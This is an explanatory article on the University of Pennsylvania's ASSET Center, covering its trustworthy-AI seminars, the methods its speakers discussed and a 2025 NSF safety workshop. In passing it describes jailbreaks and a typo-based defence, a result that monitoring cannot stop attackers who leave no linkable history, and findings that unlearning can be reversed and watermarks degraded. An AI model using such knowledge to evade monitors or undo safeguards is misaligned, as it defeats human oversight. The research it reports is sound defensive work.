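# The Penn ASSET Center's seminars, symposia and public events on trustworthy AI

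## The ASSET Center and its weekly seminar

The ASSET Center is a research center in the engineering school of the University of Pennsylvania (Penn), in Philadelphia. The name is short for "AI-enabled Systems: Safe, Explainable and Trustworthy". Its members work on software that learns from data, and on making it behave as its designers and users expect. Since September 2022 the center has run a lunchtime seminar on Wednesdays during term. Its calendar also includes symposia with Penn's medical researchers and with Amazon's cloud business, and a 2025 workshop for the US National Science Foundation.

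Penn Engineering set up the ASSET Center in the summer of 2022 as part of its Innovation in Data Engineering and Science (IDEAS) initiative. Rajeev Alur, a computer scientist known for his work in formal verification, became the first director. He still held the post in April 2026, when the student newspaper, The Daily Pennsylvanian (2026), quoted him on that month's AI events. In its founding announcement, the center promised to bring together people from machine learning, programming languages, language processing, robotics and human-computer interaction, and to connect them with the rest of the university, starting with medicine. It also said it would hire faculty and give seed money to projects that came out of the meetings.

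Alur wanted such a mixture because trust depends on who has to trust the system. A patient wearing a device that doses medication automatically may care most about safety, while a doctor reading an AI diagnosis may care more about the reasons behind it. The announcement describes a safe system as one that makes correct decisions, responds sensibly when it lacks information, and recognises when it has made a mistake. Learned systems are hard to explain because they get their internal logic from training data, so there are no programmer's instructions to read.

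The center grew quickly and had more than 40 faculty and 50 students by November 2023, according to the profile *Penn Engineering’s ASSET Center* (Pappas, 2023). The version on the center's own site describes a wide range of projects. Eric Wong's group had a defence against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules. The defence scatters tiny typos through the incoming request, and it cut the success rate of certain jailbreaks on ChatGPT from 80% to under 1%. Surbhi Goel was studying the shortcuts that language models learn in place of step-by-step reasoning. Osbert Bastani wanted chatbots to attach a probability to each answer, and was also training models on data from patients of African ancestry, who have higher rates of glaucoma. Christopher Watson, a doctoral student, was teaching a robot to ask for more supervision when it needed it.

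### Some terms

*Trustworthy AI* is AI whose behaviour gives users good reason to rely on it. The seminar's speakers disagree about what counts as a good reason, and much of their disagreement is about what kind of proof, if any, it is reasonable to ask for.

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a system satisfies a precisely stated property. It often provides a *worst-case guarantee*, a proof that the property holds for every input in a stated set. For a program that labels photographs, the set might be every image that differs from a given photograph by at most some small amount in each pixel, and the property might be that the label stays the same. A single exception in the set would make the guarantee false. The proof does not cover images outside the set.

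A *statistical guarantee* is a proof that a property holds with at least a stated probability, rather than in every case, given assumptions about the data. One example is the conformal set, the subject of a talk that Penn Engineering listed for the 2025–26 academic year. A diagnostic system that uses this method returns a list of diagnoses instead of one, and the method makes the list long enough to include the right diagnosis at least, say, 90% of the time. In symbols, P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 0.9, where X is the patient's data, Y the true diagnosis and C(X) the list. The 90% is an average over patients, so the rate can be much lower for some groups. The guarantee also assumes that new patients resemble the ones on whom the engineers calibrated the method.

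That assumption fails under *distribution shift*, a difference between the data engineers used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use. For example, when a hospital starts treating an older population, the 90% figure is no longer guaranteed.

A *foundation model* is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Large language models are the familiar example. A *neurosymbolic system* combines neural networks with explicit logic, rules or programs, partly because people can inspect and check the explicit part. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (SLES) is a National Science Foundation programme that funded research on the safety of systems that learn.

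### How the seminar runs

The seminar has kept its noon start, but its length and location have changed. Penn Engineering scheduled Wong's talk on 12 October 2022 from noon to 1:30 in room 307 of Levine Hall. In April 2024 the ASSET Center (2024) scheduled Elan Rosenfeld of Carnegie Mellon University for the same hours in the Raisler Lounge of the Towne Building. By that October the seminar was 75 minutes long, according to Penn Engineering's *ASSET Seminar* notice for Ramya Korlakai Vinayak of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The center had planned a summer move to Amy Gutmann Hall, the school's new data science building, and it scheduled its January 2025 seminars in room 414 there, which was still the seminar's room in September 2026.

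People outside Penn can join the seminar online. Almanac (2026), the university's journal of record, prints the Zoom link next to the room number. It lists no registration requirement for the seminar, though it does for several other talks in the same calendar. The notices also set no condition for attending in person, but they don't expressly invite the public to do so.

Some talks were recorded, and the ASSET Center posted one recording on its event page for Jeremias Sulam, a biomedical engineer at Johns Hopkins University who works on medical imaging and trustworthy machine learning. A recording also confirms that the talk took place. Almost everything else on public record about the seminar is an advance notice, which only shows whom Penn booked. For example, Penn Engineering's *Calendar of Events* lists an October 2023 talk on lifelong learning by Eric Eaton, a Penn researcher on robots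 that keep learning new tasks, and Penn Engineering listed the same title again the following spring. He may have given the talk twice, but more likely the first date was cancelled.

The ASSET Center describes its seminar as weekly, which is nearly accurate. Penn scheduled ASSET talks on five consecutive Wednesdays in October and early November 2023. Between 5 March and 2 April 2025, there were four talks in five weeks, according to Penn Engineering.

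### Who has spoken

The series began with speakers from Penn. In September 2022, the statistician Weijie Su presented a scheme for scoring research papers partly on their authors' own judgement. Kostas Daniilidis, who works on robot vision, spoke that month about equivariance, the design of networks whose output changes predictably when the input does, for instance when someone rotates a picture. In October, Wong spoke about transfer learning and asked what a model carries over when engineers train it on one large dataset and reuse it for another job. The listing is incomplete even for these two months. The ASSET Center's *Calendar of Events* has two more Wednesday events that September, one a week before Su's talk and one a week after, with no title or speaker for either.

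By spring 2023 most speakers came from outside Penn. Penn Engineering's *Calendar of Events*, which is complete for the six Wednesdays from 29 March to 3 May, lists talks on five of them. Two speakers were from Penn: Dinesh Jayaraman, a roboticist, and Kevin Johnson, who spoke on AI in medical care. Gilmer Valdes of the University of California, San Francisco, spoke on a way of training sparser neural networks, Aleksander Madry of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on how data shapes what models learn, and Swarat Chaudhuri of the University of Texas at Austin on neurosymbolic programming for science. In that autumn's run of five Wednesday talks, Eaton was the only speaker from Penn. The visitors were Michael Littman (Brown), Baishakhi Ray (Columbia), Sanjit Seshia (Berkeley) and A. Feder Cooper (Cornell), who spoke on copyright and generative AI.

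The speakers in spring 2024 were younger. Of the ten talks that Penn Engineering listed with speakers and abstracts, six were by outside researchers at or just past the end of their doctorates: Rosenfeld, Andrew Ilyas, Sarah Cen and Max Simchowitz of MIT, Chudi Zhong of Duke, and Micah Goldblum of New York University. Tatsu Hashimoto of Stanford was the seventh visitor. Ilyas and Zhong both surveyed their own research, as is usual in a job talk, and the center had said from the start that it meant to hire. It may also have used the seminar to recruit, though the notices are inconclusive.

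Speakers from 2025 on are harder to identify. Penn Engineering listed Yao Fu (Edinburgh), Işil Dillig (Texas at Austin), and Matt Fredrikson and Virginia Smith (both Carnegie Mellon) for spring 2025. The center's page for 19 February, *Sarah Wiegreffe (Ai2)*, adds Wiegreffe, from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, and shows Meena Jagadeesan of Berkeley as the previous event.

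Almanac announced seminars by Furong Huang of Maryland on 10 September 2025, Guy Van den Broeck of the University of California, Los Angeles, on 17 September, and Yiqiao Zhong of Wisconsin–Madison on 24 September. Kyunghyun Cho of New York University was scheduled to speak on 10 December. Penn AI published its notice, *ASSET Seminar feat. Kyunghyun Cho*, before the talk had a title.

Penn Engineering's *ASSET Seminar* notice for Yuanyuan Shi of the University of California, San Diego, who was scheduled for 25 February 2026, also has "Title TBD". A later listing includes a talk on learning-based control of power grids, which is almost certainly hers, since that is her field. Ellen Vitercik of Stanford, who studies machine learning for algorithm design, was scheduled to speak on 8 April, according to Penn AI's *ASSET Seminar featuring Ellen Vitercik*.

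The only seminar on record for autumn 2026 is a talk by Vidya Muthukumar of the Georgia Institute of Technology on how robust neural networks are to distribution shift. It was scheduled for 9 September, two days before an all-day symposium with Amazon's cloud division. The *Almanac* update that lists the talk covers events only up to 15 September, so it doesn't show what was planned for the rest of the term.

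### Counting them

The table below counts speakers by where they worked. Only the two 2023 rows cover every Wednesday in their period. None of the 2025 or 2026 rows covers a full term, because Penn's archive for those years mostly lists talk titles without speakers' names.

| Period | Speakers named | Penn | Other universities | Outside universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September–October 2022 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
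| 29 March–3 May 2023 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 October–1 November 2023 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Spring 2024 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Spring 2025 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Autumn 2025–April 2026 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 0 |

After the first autumn, Penn people hold 8 of 34 places, about a quarter, counting Eaton twice. The zero for spring 2025 is weak evidence, since several of that term's talks have no speaker listed. The last column looks more reliable. None of the named speakers came from a company, and the only one from outside a university came from a non-profit.

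Company researchers do speak at Penn, but on the evidence so far they do so at seminars other than ASSET's. The engineering school runs several, including one for the computer science department and another for GRASP, its robotics laboratory. On 4 October 2023, the day of Littman's talk, GRASP hosted Andy Zeng of Google DeepMind, and two days later it hosted a speaker from Boston Dynamics' AI arm.

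The seminar's topics are easier to count than its speakers, because some talks' titles survive without the speakers' names, though sorting the talks by topic takes some judgement. Of the ten talks in spring 2024, four were about the theory and reliability of machine learning in general, two were about language models, and two were about robots and other physical systems. Zhong's talk was on interpretable models and Cen's was on legal accountability.

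For the later period, Penn Engineering's archive and its continuation into spring 2026 list 15 ASSET titles. Five concern how language models reason, generalise or improve while answering. Three are about testing and auditing, including a defence of the often mocked practice of chasing leaderboard scores, a talk on audits of language models and the agents that companies build on them, and a talk on how to tell whether a model has understood the world. Two deal with statistical uncertainty, one with provable trust, and one with power grids. The remaining three are on applications. The share of the programme about language models rose from a fifth to at least a third, or more if the talk on audits is included.

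The archive doesn't give a reliable total for the series, because Penn's web calendar also files other seminars under the ASSET tag. On one archive page, four of the ten entries are talks from FOLDS, a separate series on the mathematics of learning, so multiplying the number of pages by ten would badly overstate the number of ASSET seminars.

Not every ASSET seminar is about safety, even on a generous reading. Su's talk in the opening month was about peer review. Zachary Ives, a Penn computer scientist, presented AIRFoundry, a project that applies AI to the discovery and synthesis of RNA, the molecule used in the main COVID vaccines. A March 2026 talk covered generating time series, such as a synthetic heart trace from a patient's medical record; Penn Engineering's *Events for March 25, 2026* (2026) gives the title but no speaker. Hamsa Bastani, of Penn's business school, was scheduled in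 October 2025 to discuss three large field studies of how AI affects students' learning, under a title about unintended consequences. That topic counts as AI safety only if the term includes harm to users' own skills, which it probably does under Alur's founding idea of trust, since that idea considers who is relying on the system.

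## What seminar speakers say makes AI trustworthy

By April 2024, Aaron Roth, a Penn computer scientist who works on privacy and fairness, thought "trustworthy machine learning" had become a buzzword. In the abstract for his ASSET talk that month, *What Should We “Trust” in Trustworthy Machine Learning?*, he asked exactly what promise people should trust.

To trust an AI system, some other speakers want a proof, some a known error rate, and some an explanation that people can check or an audit by outsiders. Two speakers in 2025 argued that several popular safeguards can't provide the assurance they seem to offer. Penn posted recordings of Jeremias Sulam's talk, Gagandeep Singh's talk and Eric Wong's 2025 talk, so all three certainly took place.

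### Proof

Singh, of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, argued for proof-based methods in his 14 January 2026 talk, *Formal Methods for Language Model Systems*. He disputed the common view that formal methods are too rigid and too slow for today's language models. He presented methods for checking safety properties such as secure code generation, for steering a model's output as it is generated, and for building agents that provably keep to limits on privacy or resource use. He claimed these methods give stronger guarantees than benchmarks or red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. In an abstract that Lummis (2026) circulated in *GSAI Seminar May 2026*, an invitation to an online series on AI with guaranteed safety, Singh called formal verification "a necessary foundation" for reliable systems and said it needed substantial investment.

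A standard property in this field is local robustness. A network f is locally robust at an input x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x.

In the earlier photograph example, x might be a picture of a stop sign and ε the largest change allowed in any pixel. Ordinary testing can't guarantee such a property, according to *Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), the notice for a talk at TU Graz in Austria. There are too many inputs to try. If each pixel of a 100-by-100 grey image may move up or down by up to two levels, there are 5 to the power of 10,000 variants.

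One common method passes ranges of values through the network. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The verifier repeats this layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is higher than the highest possible score for every other label, the network is robust at that photograph. The method never proves a false property, but it sometimes fails to prove a true one because the ranges tend to widen as they pass through the layers.

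Language models need a different approach, because one prompt can produce many responses, each with its own probability. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), which Singh co-wrote, computes firm bounds on the probability that a response is acceptable. The user supplies a prompt and an automatic checker, such as a program that flags insecure code. BEAVER explores the possible responses as a branching tree of tokens (words or pieces of words), always extending the most probable unfinished branch. The checker passes or fails each completed response. The chance of an acceptable response is at least the total probability of the responses that passed, and at most one minus the total probability of those that failed.

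If, after some minutes, the passes add up to a probability of 0.60 and the failures to 0.15, with 0.25 unexplored, the chance of an acceptable response is between 0.60 and 0.85. The paper's rule requires at least 0.9, so the prompt already counts as risky. The bounds hold even if the search stops early.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on five models with public weights, the largest with 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts for each of three tasks. On prompts chosen to draw out toxic text, BEAVER certified 281 of the 300 as risky for Google's Gemma-3-12B, while a verifier that samples responses at random certified 52 on the same budget. Across all five models, the ratio of BEAVER's certifications to the sampling verifier's was 7.6 to 1 on toxicity but only 1.2 to 1 on insecure code. Each prompt took about two minutes. These figures come from a revision of the paper made later in 2026,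 so Singh may not have shown them at Penn.

The main objection to proof is that it covers less than people think. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, says that formal verification gives a 100% guarantee under stated assumptions, but that current methods can't give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) warns that guarantees are only as good as the model of reality behind them. A proof also depends on somebody writing down the right property to prove. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes attaching a mathematical certificate to an AI agent's important actions, but the certificate covers only the rule as somebody encoded it, and the paper leaves it to governance to decide whether that rule is right.

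Wadhwa and colleagues reply that benchmarks and red teaming depend on the same checkers, so an unreliable checker makes those unreliable too. That is a fair comparison with testing, but it does little for a user who takes "verified" to mean "harmless". The objection about frontier systems is harder to answer. BEAVER showed that exact bounds are possible for large models, which most researchers had thought infeasible, but it capped responses at 32 tokens, roughly a sentence or two, and longer responses take more computation. An agent may write many thousands of tokens during a job. Singh's proposal to build agents within fixed limits looks more promising here, because a spending limit is far easier to state precisely than harmlessness.

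Işil Dillig of the University of Texas at Austin had planned to present another approach to proof on 30 April 2025. In *program synthesis*, software writes a program from examples or demonstrations. The abstract for *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) describes a version where neural networks handle perception and guide the search for a program, and symbolic reasoning does the rest. Dillig's applications were image editing, data extraction and teaching robots by demonstration. For instance, a user might want to blur every face but one in a set of photographs, so a network finds the faces and a short program decides which to blur. *Bridging the Gap Between Learning and Programming* (2024), an earlier ASSET talk, gave the general motive, which is that software built by learning tends to lose the modularity and interpretability of ordinary code.

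Dillig also promised to present recent advances in ensuring that such programs are correct. But even a correct program will leave a face visible if the network misses it. Because the network and the program are separate, people can still see where the error came from, which they could not with a single large network.

Singh's group doesn't rely on proof alone either. *Lumos* (2025), its language for writing down what a model should do, treats practical certification of language models as statistical. BEAVER, too, turns statistical once the question goes beyond individual prompts. From a random sample of adversarial prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of such prompts are risky for every model in the test for leaked email addresses. (Their introduction gives 42% for all three tasks, but their results put the floor at 27% for insecure code and as low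 as 14% for toxicity.)

### Statistical guarantees

Roth had described a precise promise of this kind well before he asked what the promise should be. He was the speaker for 7 September 2022, probably in one of the two slots that the center's calendar leaves blank that month. His subject was *conformal prediction*, the method behind the lists of diagnoses described earlier. In the same symbols as before, the guarantee is

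P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the error rate that the user will accept, 10% in the earlier example.

Suppose a hospital has a program that gives each possible diagnosis a probability. Engineers take 99 past patients whose true diagnoses are known and who must not have been in the program's training data. For each patient, they compute a score, which is one minus the probability the program gave to the true diagnosis. With α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Say it is 0.85. For a new patient, the list contains every diagnosis with a score of 0.85 or less, meaning a probability of at least 0.15. If the program gives pneumonia 0.55, bronchitis 0.25 and heart failure 0.12, the doctor sees pneumonia and bronchitis.

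This works because, if the new patient is just like the others, the score for their true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the 99 old scores (ignoring ties). The score falls at or below the threshold exactly when it takes one of the lowest 90 places, so the list contains the true diagnosis 90% of the time. This holds even if the program is poor, but a poor program gets high scores and therefore produces long lists.

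The argument requires the data to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling the 100 patients must leave the probabilities unchanged. If the hospital begins to receive sicker patients with more unusual symptoms, new scores will tend to rank near the top. If a quarter of them exceed 0.85, for example, the true coverage falls to 75%, and the calculation does not reveal the drop.

In *Robust and Equitable Uncertainty Estimation* (2022), Roth raised this objection himself, along with the problem that averages can hide poor results for some groups. He responded with a technique, developed with Osbert Bastani and others, whose lists keep the right coverage both for overlapping groups and when the data change unexpectedly.

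This promise is weaker than it sounds because Roth meant *empirical* coverage, the share of lists in an actual run of predictions that turned out to contain the right answer. A simple method of this type (Roth's is more elaborate) adjusts the threshold as results come in. It raises the threshold by nine small steps after each miss and lowers it by one after each hit, so the threshold can settle only if there is one miss for every nine hits, whatever the patients are like. But the hospital has to find out the true diagnoses, and coverage may be poor for a while after a sudden change, so the long-run figure is little help to a patient who arrives during that period.

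Roth has since focused more on *calibration*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. In a more recent talk at the University of Massachusetts, *Calibration in the Age of AI*, he called calibration "a trustworthy interface between prediction and decision making", because people can act on such numbers without knowing how the program produced them. He also presented results on how much data is needed for multicalibration, the stricter requirement that forecasts be calibrated within many groups at once.

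Sulam also favored exact claims in his March 2025 talk on medical imaging, *From Data to Insights*. He described *testing by betting*, which checks whether a classifier relies on a concept that people understand, such as a visible bleed in a brain scan. The tester starts with one dollar and bets repeatedly against the claim that the concept makes no difference. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. A tester who reaches 20 dollars can reject the claim and stop. Sulam also covered fairness guarantees for incomplete data, such as hospital records that omit patients' race. His method uses another variable, called a proxy, in place of the missing one.

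Researchers have begun to extend these guarantees to generated text. *C-SafeGen* (2026) computes an upper limit on a language model's rate of unsafe output, and the true rate exceeds the limit with only a small, chosen probability. Exchangeability is a more serious problem here than in a hospital because attackers, unlike patients, choose their inputs to defeat the system. A limit calibrated on ordinary requests is therefore a poor guide to how often attackers' prompts will produce unsafe output.

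### Explanation and outside scrutiny

Other speakers want people to be able to examine the system. Lyle Ungar, who works on language and psychology at Penn, presented an early version of this view in his November 2023 talk, *What Constitutes a Good Explanation?* The talk was about *Shapley values*, a popular way of dividing credit for a prediction among its input features. The method adds the features to the model's input one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with the average change it causes in the prediction. Ungar complained that people use these numbers without being clear about what they mean.

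Correlated features show the problem. Suppose a patient's blood pressure raises a model's estimate of surgical risk by 10 points, and the hospital has ten almost identical readings of it. Whichever reading comes first gets all 10 points, and the others get none. Each comes first in a tenth of the orders, so each gets a value of 1. The patient's age, worth 3 points, then appears to matter more than any blood pressure reading, although blood pressure matters over three times as much. *Explainable Deep Learning Models*, the ASSET Center's page on Ungar's project, suggests fixing this by computing the value for a set of features together. In the talk, Ungar also favoured features at a level between the raw data and the prediction. For example, "smiles often" is more useful than a list of pixels for explaining why a model rates a person on video as warm. He drew his examples from medical outcomes,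 images and first impressions of people.

There are reasons to doubt that explanations earn trust. Wong, in *The Road to Explainable AI v2.0* (2023), an ASSET talk two months before Ungar's, said that researchers have many interpretability methods but no clear consensus. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argued that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, and that people build trust by interacting with the system. There is also newer evidence that a plausible explanation can mislead. Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Wadhwa and colleagues checked whether the answers matched it. When the reasoning contained secure code, the answer still had more than a 10% chance of being insecure in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for another. For toxic text, the mismatch rate was 3% to 6%. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have missed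 these failures. The study used only ten prompts per task, so the exact rates may not carry over.

The best reply is to test whether an explanation is true. Sulam's betting method does this for classifiers. Sarah Wiegreffe, then at the Allen Institute for AI, studies the inner workings of language models. In her talk for February 2025, *Demystifying the Inner Workings of Language Models*, she proposed using her findings both to improve models and to give users explanations they can trust. Her slides for a 2023 talk, *Two Views of LM Interpretability*, include a suitable test, in which researchers change something inside the model and see whether its prediction changes. If changing a component that an explanation credits makes no difference to the prediction, the explanation is probably wrong.

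Sarah Cen, then a doctoral student at MIT, considered who has the right to ask for an explanation. The abstract for her February talk, *Paths to AI Accountability* (2024), defines accountability as determining who owes responsibility, and to whom. Her case study was how social media companies filter what each user sees, and she planned to review ways of auditing this filtering that draw on hypothesis testing, causal inference and language models. An auditor might, for example, compare the feeds of two sets of accounts that are alike except for the users' stated age. If the feeds differed by more than chance allows, the company would owe an explanation. Cen's thesis defence that August, under the same title, covered this kind of measurement along with better design and regulation.

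An audit like this doesn't need access to the company's code, which is its great practical advantage over proof and interpretability. But auditors see only a sample of behaviour, so they can easily miss rare failures. The company can also change the system the next day. Cen listed how much transparency monitoring needs as an open question, and the answer surely depends on the harm. Feeds are probably enough to catch a steady bias against one age group, but auditors would need much more to rule out a dangerous response that occurs once in a million requests. Tianlong Chen of the University of North Carolina was due to speak in October 2025 about auditing language models and the agents built on them, but the notice for *Auditing Large Language Model Ecosystems* (2025) has no abstract.

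### Limits

In his talk of 3 September 2025, *Provable vs Impossible Trust*, Wong moved on from his 2023 complaint and presented explanations of a model's reasoning that are certified as reliable and fit experts' knowledge. He also covered a simple way to steer models to follow rules. He ended with an impossibility result showing that monitoring can't reliably stop attackers who leave no history that a monitor could use to connect their requests.

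The impossibility proof assumes a particular kind of attacker, so monitoring may still catch careless people, who are presumably the majority. Wong seems to have meant the result as a guide for defenders, since he paired it with the question of "what safety defenses should be doing".

Virginia Smith of Carnegie Mellon had made a broader case against current safeguards that spring in *Getting Lost in ML Safety Vibes* (2025), a talk Penn scheduled for 2 April. She criticized safety methods that developers add after training a model, and named three. *Unlearning* tries to make a model forget some of its training data, *guardrails* filter inputs or outputs, and *watermarks* hide a pattern in generated text so that others can tell a machine wrote it. According to Smith, these methods look good in isolation, hence the "vibes" of the title, but are brittle in larger systems. Her group found that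 a small amount of extra data can bring back supposedly forgotten data, that the usual benchmarks for unlearning hide such weaknesses, and that simple attacks degrade existing watermarks.

The defence from Wong's group that scatters typos through a request is also an addition of this type. Its success rate against certain jailbreaks is impressive, but by Smith's argument it should be measured in a complete product, attacked by people who know about the defence.

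Smith instead proposed safety by design, which means building safety into a model during its development. Wadhwa and colleagues object that this can make the model significantly less capable. Singh, one of Wadhwa's co-authors, disagrees or is at least more hopeful. He told his Penn audience that formal methods can train models that are both safer and better at their tasks. Even if he is right, safety by design helps only those who train models. According to Smith's abstract, applications increasingly rely on pretrained models whose workings are hidden from their users. A hospital that rents such a model can't redesign it, so for now it has to rely on the kind of safeguard that Smith showed to be weak.

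## The 2025 workshop on how to define and guarantee safety

The ASSET Center hosted the NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI at Penn on 26 February 2025. About 80 researchers and officials discussed what safety by design would have to achieve, five weeks before Smith was due to call for it. The one-day workshop was by invitation only and was also the grantees' meeting for SLES, the research programme of the National Science Foundation (NSF).

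### The grant programme

NSF launched SLES in February 2023 with two private partners, Open Philanthropy and the Good Ventures Foundation. The call for proposals, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million over two years for about nine projects a year. Small projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and large ones, which had to include experiments on a real system, could receive up to $1.5 million over four. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. The partners could observe the review process, but NSF chose the winners, and the partners' employees could not take part in proposals.

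Applicants had to state precisely what they meant by safety and give rigorous evidence for it. But NSF thought verifying a learned component for every possible input might be "difficult, if not impossible". It expected many guarantees to rest on data from realistic, suitably pessimistic conditions. It also excluded research on defending systems against adversaries.

NSF gave the first 11 projects $10.9 million. Penn won two of the awards, one jointly with Berkeley. One award was for robots that learn by trial and error within stated safety limits, and the other was for balancing safety against a system's need to gather data in unfamiliar surroundings.

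### The day and its guests

The agenda on the ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI* page began with three 25-minute invited talks. Moshe Vardi of Rice University spoke on autonomous systems with neural controllers, Olga Russakovsky of Princeton on "Data, Models, Society", and Aaron Roth on uncertainty, which was also the subject of his first ASSET seminar. Then 21 grantees gave lightning talks in a 90-minute session, with a little over four minutes each. Most of them worked on robots, vehicles or control, though Hanlin Zhang of Harvard spoke on the impossibility of strong watermarks, one of the safeguards that Smith criticised. There were also 21 posters, six of them by lightning-talk speakers.

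In the afternoon, participants split into four working groups for 90 minutes. Hadas Kress-Gazit of Cornell led the group on defining safety, René Vidal of Penn led the group on design, Corina Păsăreanu of NASA Ames and Carnegie Mellon led the group on analysis, and Greg Durrett of the University of Texas at Austin led the group on attacks and defences. Their discussions form the body of the workshop's report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025). The report also lists 82 people, including the organiser, Rajeev Alur, and the four group leaders.

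| Institution | People |
|---|---|
| Penn | 13 |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | 7 |
| NSF | 6 |
| Princeton, Carnegie Mellon, George Mason | 4 each |
| UCLA, Ohio State, Texas at Austin | 3 each |
| Cornell, Georgia Tech, Virginia, Wisconsin–Madison, Delaware | 2 each |
| 23 other universities and colleges | 1 each |
| IBM Research, Galois | 1 each |

The only companies are in the last row. None of the leading AI developers is on the list, nor is Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures. The list may be slightly incomplete, because it omits Alexander Robey, who had a poster on the agenda.

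Most grantees had a background in control theory, formal methods or cyber-physical systems (machines controlled by software). Their methods suit an aircraft or a robot, because engineers can write equations for its motion and say which states are dangerous. Nobody can do that for a chatbot or a program that recommends treatments. The organisers therefore also invited machine-learning theorists, who study what guarantees designers can build into a learning algorithm, and language researchers, who try to make foundation models more factual and logical. According to *Science of Safe AI*, the field also needs specialists in human-AI interaction to find out what guarantees people want, but the organisers don't mention them among the groups they added.

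### What counts as safe

Control engineers usually define safety by the state of the system. A drone is safe if it never hits the ceiling, and a car if it never exceeds the speed limit. In symbols, the state x must stay inside a safe set S:

x(t) ∈ S at every time t.

Engineers look for a *forward invariant* set, one that the system cannot leave once it is inside. For the drone, "below the ceiling" is not such a set. Suppose the ceiling is 3 metres high and the drone can reduce its climbing speed by at most a = 10 metres per second each second. At a height of h = 2.5 metres and a climbing speed of v = 4 metres per second, it needs another v²/2a = 16/20 = 0.8 metres to stop, so it will hit the ceiling whatever the controller does. A set that works contains only heights and climbing speeds for which h + v²/2a is below 3.

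Other participants considered a system safe if it withstands deliberate manipulation by an attacker with specified capabilities. Local robustness, the property in the stop-sign example, is one such definition.

Another group started from the people around the system. They would call a system unsafe if it can't communicate its limitations, or if it gets the right answer for the wrong reason. For instance, a model's answers might look excellent at one hospital because it detects cancer by recognising a label that the hospital puts on the scans of its sickest patients.

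Participants agreed that harm depends on context. A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of somebody who needs assistance, but a rule that mentions only the spill treats the two cases alike. Engineers could resolve much of the disagreement by adding the place and the resident to their description of the state. They can also model an attacker mathematically as a pessimistic assumption about who chooses the inputs. Perceived safety is harder to include because people may feel unsafe near a robot that has never broken a rule.

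Kress-Gazit's group wanted specification languages that could express perceived safety alongside absolute and statistical requirements, and shared benchmarks with a variety of safety problems and measures. The benchmarks could help settle the argument if researchers recorded rule violations, successful attacks and harm to people for the same machines. If the violations and attacks predicted the harm well, engineers could keep their simpler definitions.

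### Where safety belongs in a design

Vidal's group discussed whether safety should be a constraint, a loss term or an architectural choice. The *loss* is the number that training tries to make small. A designer who treats safety as a loss term minimises

L + λV,

where L is the system's error at its task, V measures safety violations, and λ is the weight the designer gives them. A designer who treats safety as a constraint minimises L alone, but accepts only systems whose V is below a limit.

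Suppose a fast delivery robot has an L of 2 and breaks a safety rule on 5% of its trips, while a slow one has an L of 4 and never breaks the rule. With λ = 10, the fast robot scores 2 + 10 × 0.05 = 2.5, which is better than the slow robot's 4, but with λ = 100 it scores 7, which is worse. A constraint that V must not exceed 1% excludes the fast robot however fast it is.

The architectural option is to make a separate part of the system responsible for safety. In one SLES project, Princeton researchers set out to build a supervisor that monitors a robot's actions and intervenes when necessary.

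The participants asked for safety to be "a first-class design objective" in every part of a system's development, but did not choose between these options. They did give a good argument against relying on a loss term. Safety goals may conflict, or there may be no sensible way to compare them, but a single loss still forces the designer to weight them against each other.

A constraint avoids that problem, but a system that meets it in training can still violate it elsewhere. Vidal's group complained that researchers often test vision systems against small artificial changes to pixels, when the practical threats include rain and fog. A supervisor can still help after the learned part has failed, but only if it recognises the danger, which is hard because it often has no correct answer to compare with while the system is running.

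A supervisor looks like the best of the three approaches for a robot that can safely stop. It is less obviously right for medicine, where withholding a recommendation can also hurt the patient. Researchers could compare the approaches by training the same robot in each way, matching the versions on task performance, and counting violations in weather that was not in their training data.

### When a worst-case guarantee is worth the cost

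Păsăreanu's group used ACAS Xu, a family of neural networks for preventing collisions between unmanned aircraft and other aircraft, as an example of what formal verification can do. The inputs are a few numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and a single mistake could be fatal. A verifier can check a rule like "never report the way as clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching" for every distance and speed in a stated range. Researchers use these networks as a standard benchmark and compare their tools on a growing set of such problems at VNN-COMP, an annual competition.

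Verification becomes much harder as networks grow. It is also difficult for properties that have no formula, such as whether a picture contains a pedestrian. Participants also raised the concern that preparing for an exaggerated worst case could make a system overly cautious and therefore less safe. For example, a car that brakes for every shadow may cause a crash behind it.

Statistical guarantees are more practical for complex systems, but they can miss rare failures. If a system fails with probability p on each of n independent tests, it passes them all with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. After n tests without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show a rate below one in a million, they need roughly three million tests without a failure. At one failure per million decisions, a fleet that makes ten million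 decisions a day could still fail ten times a day.

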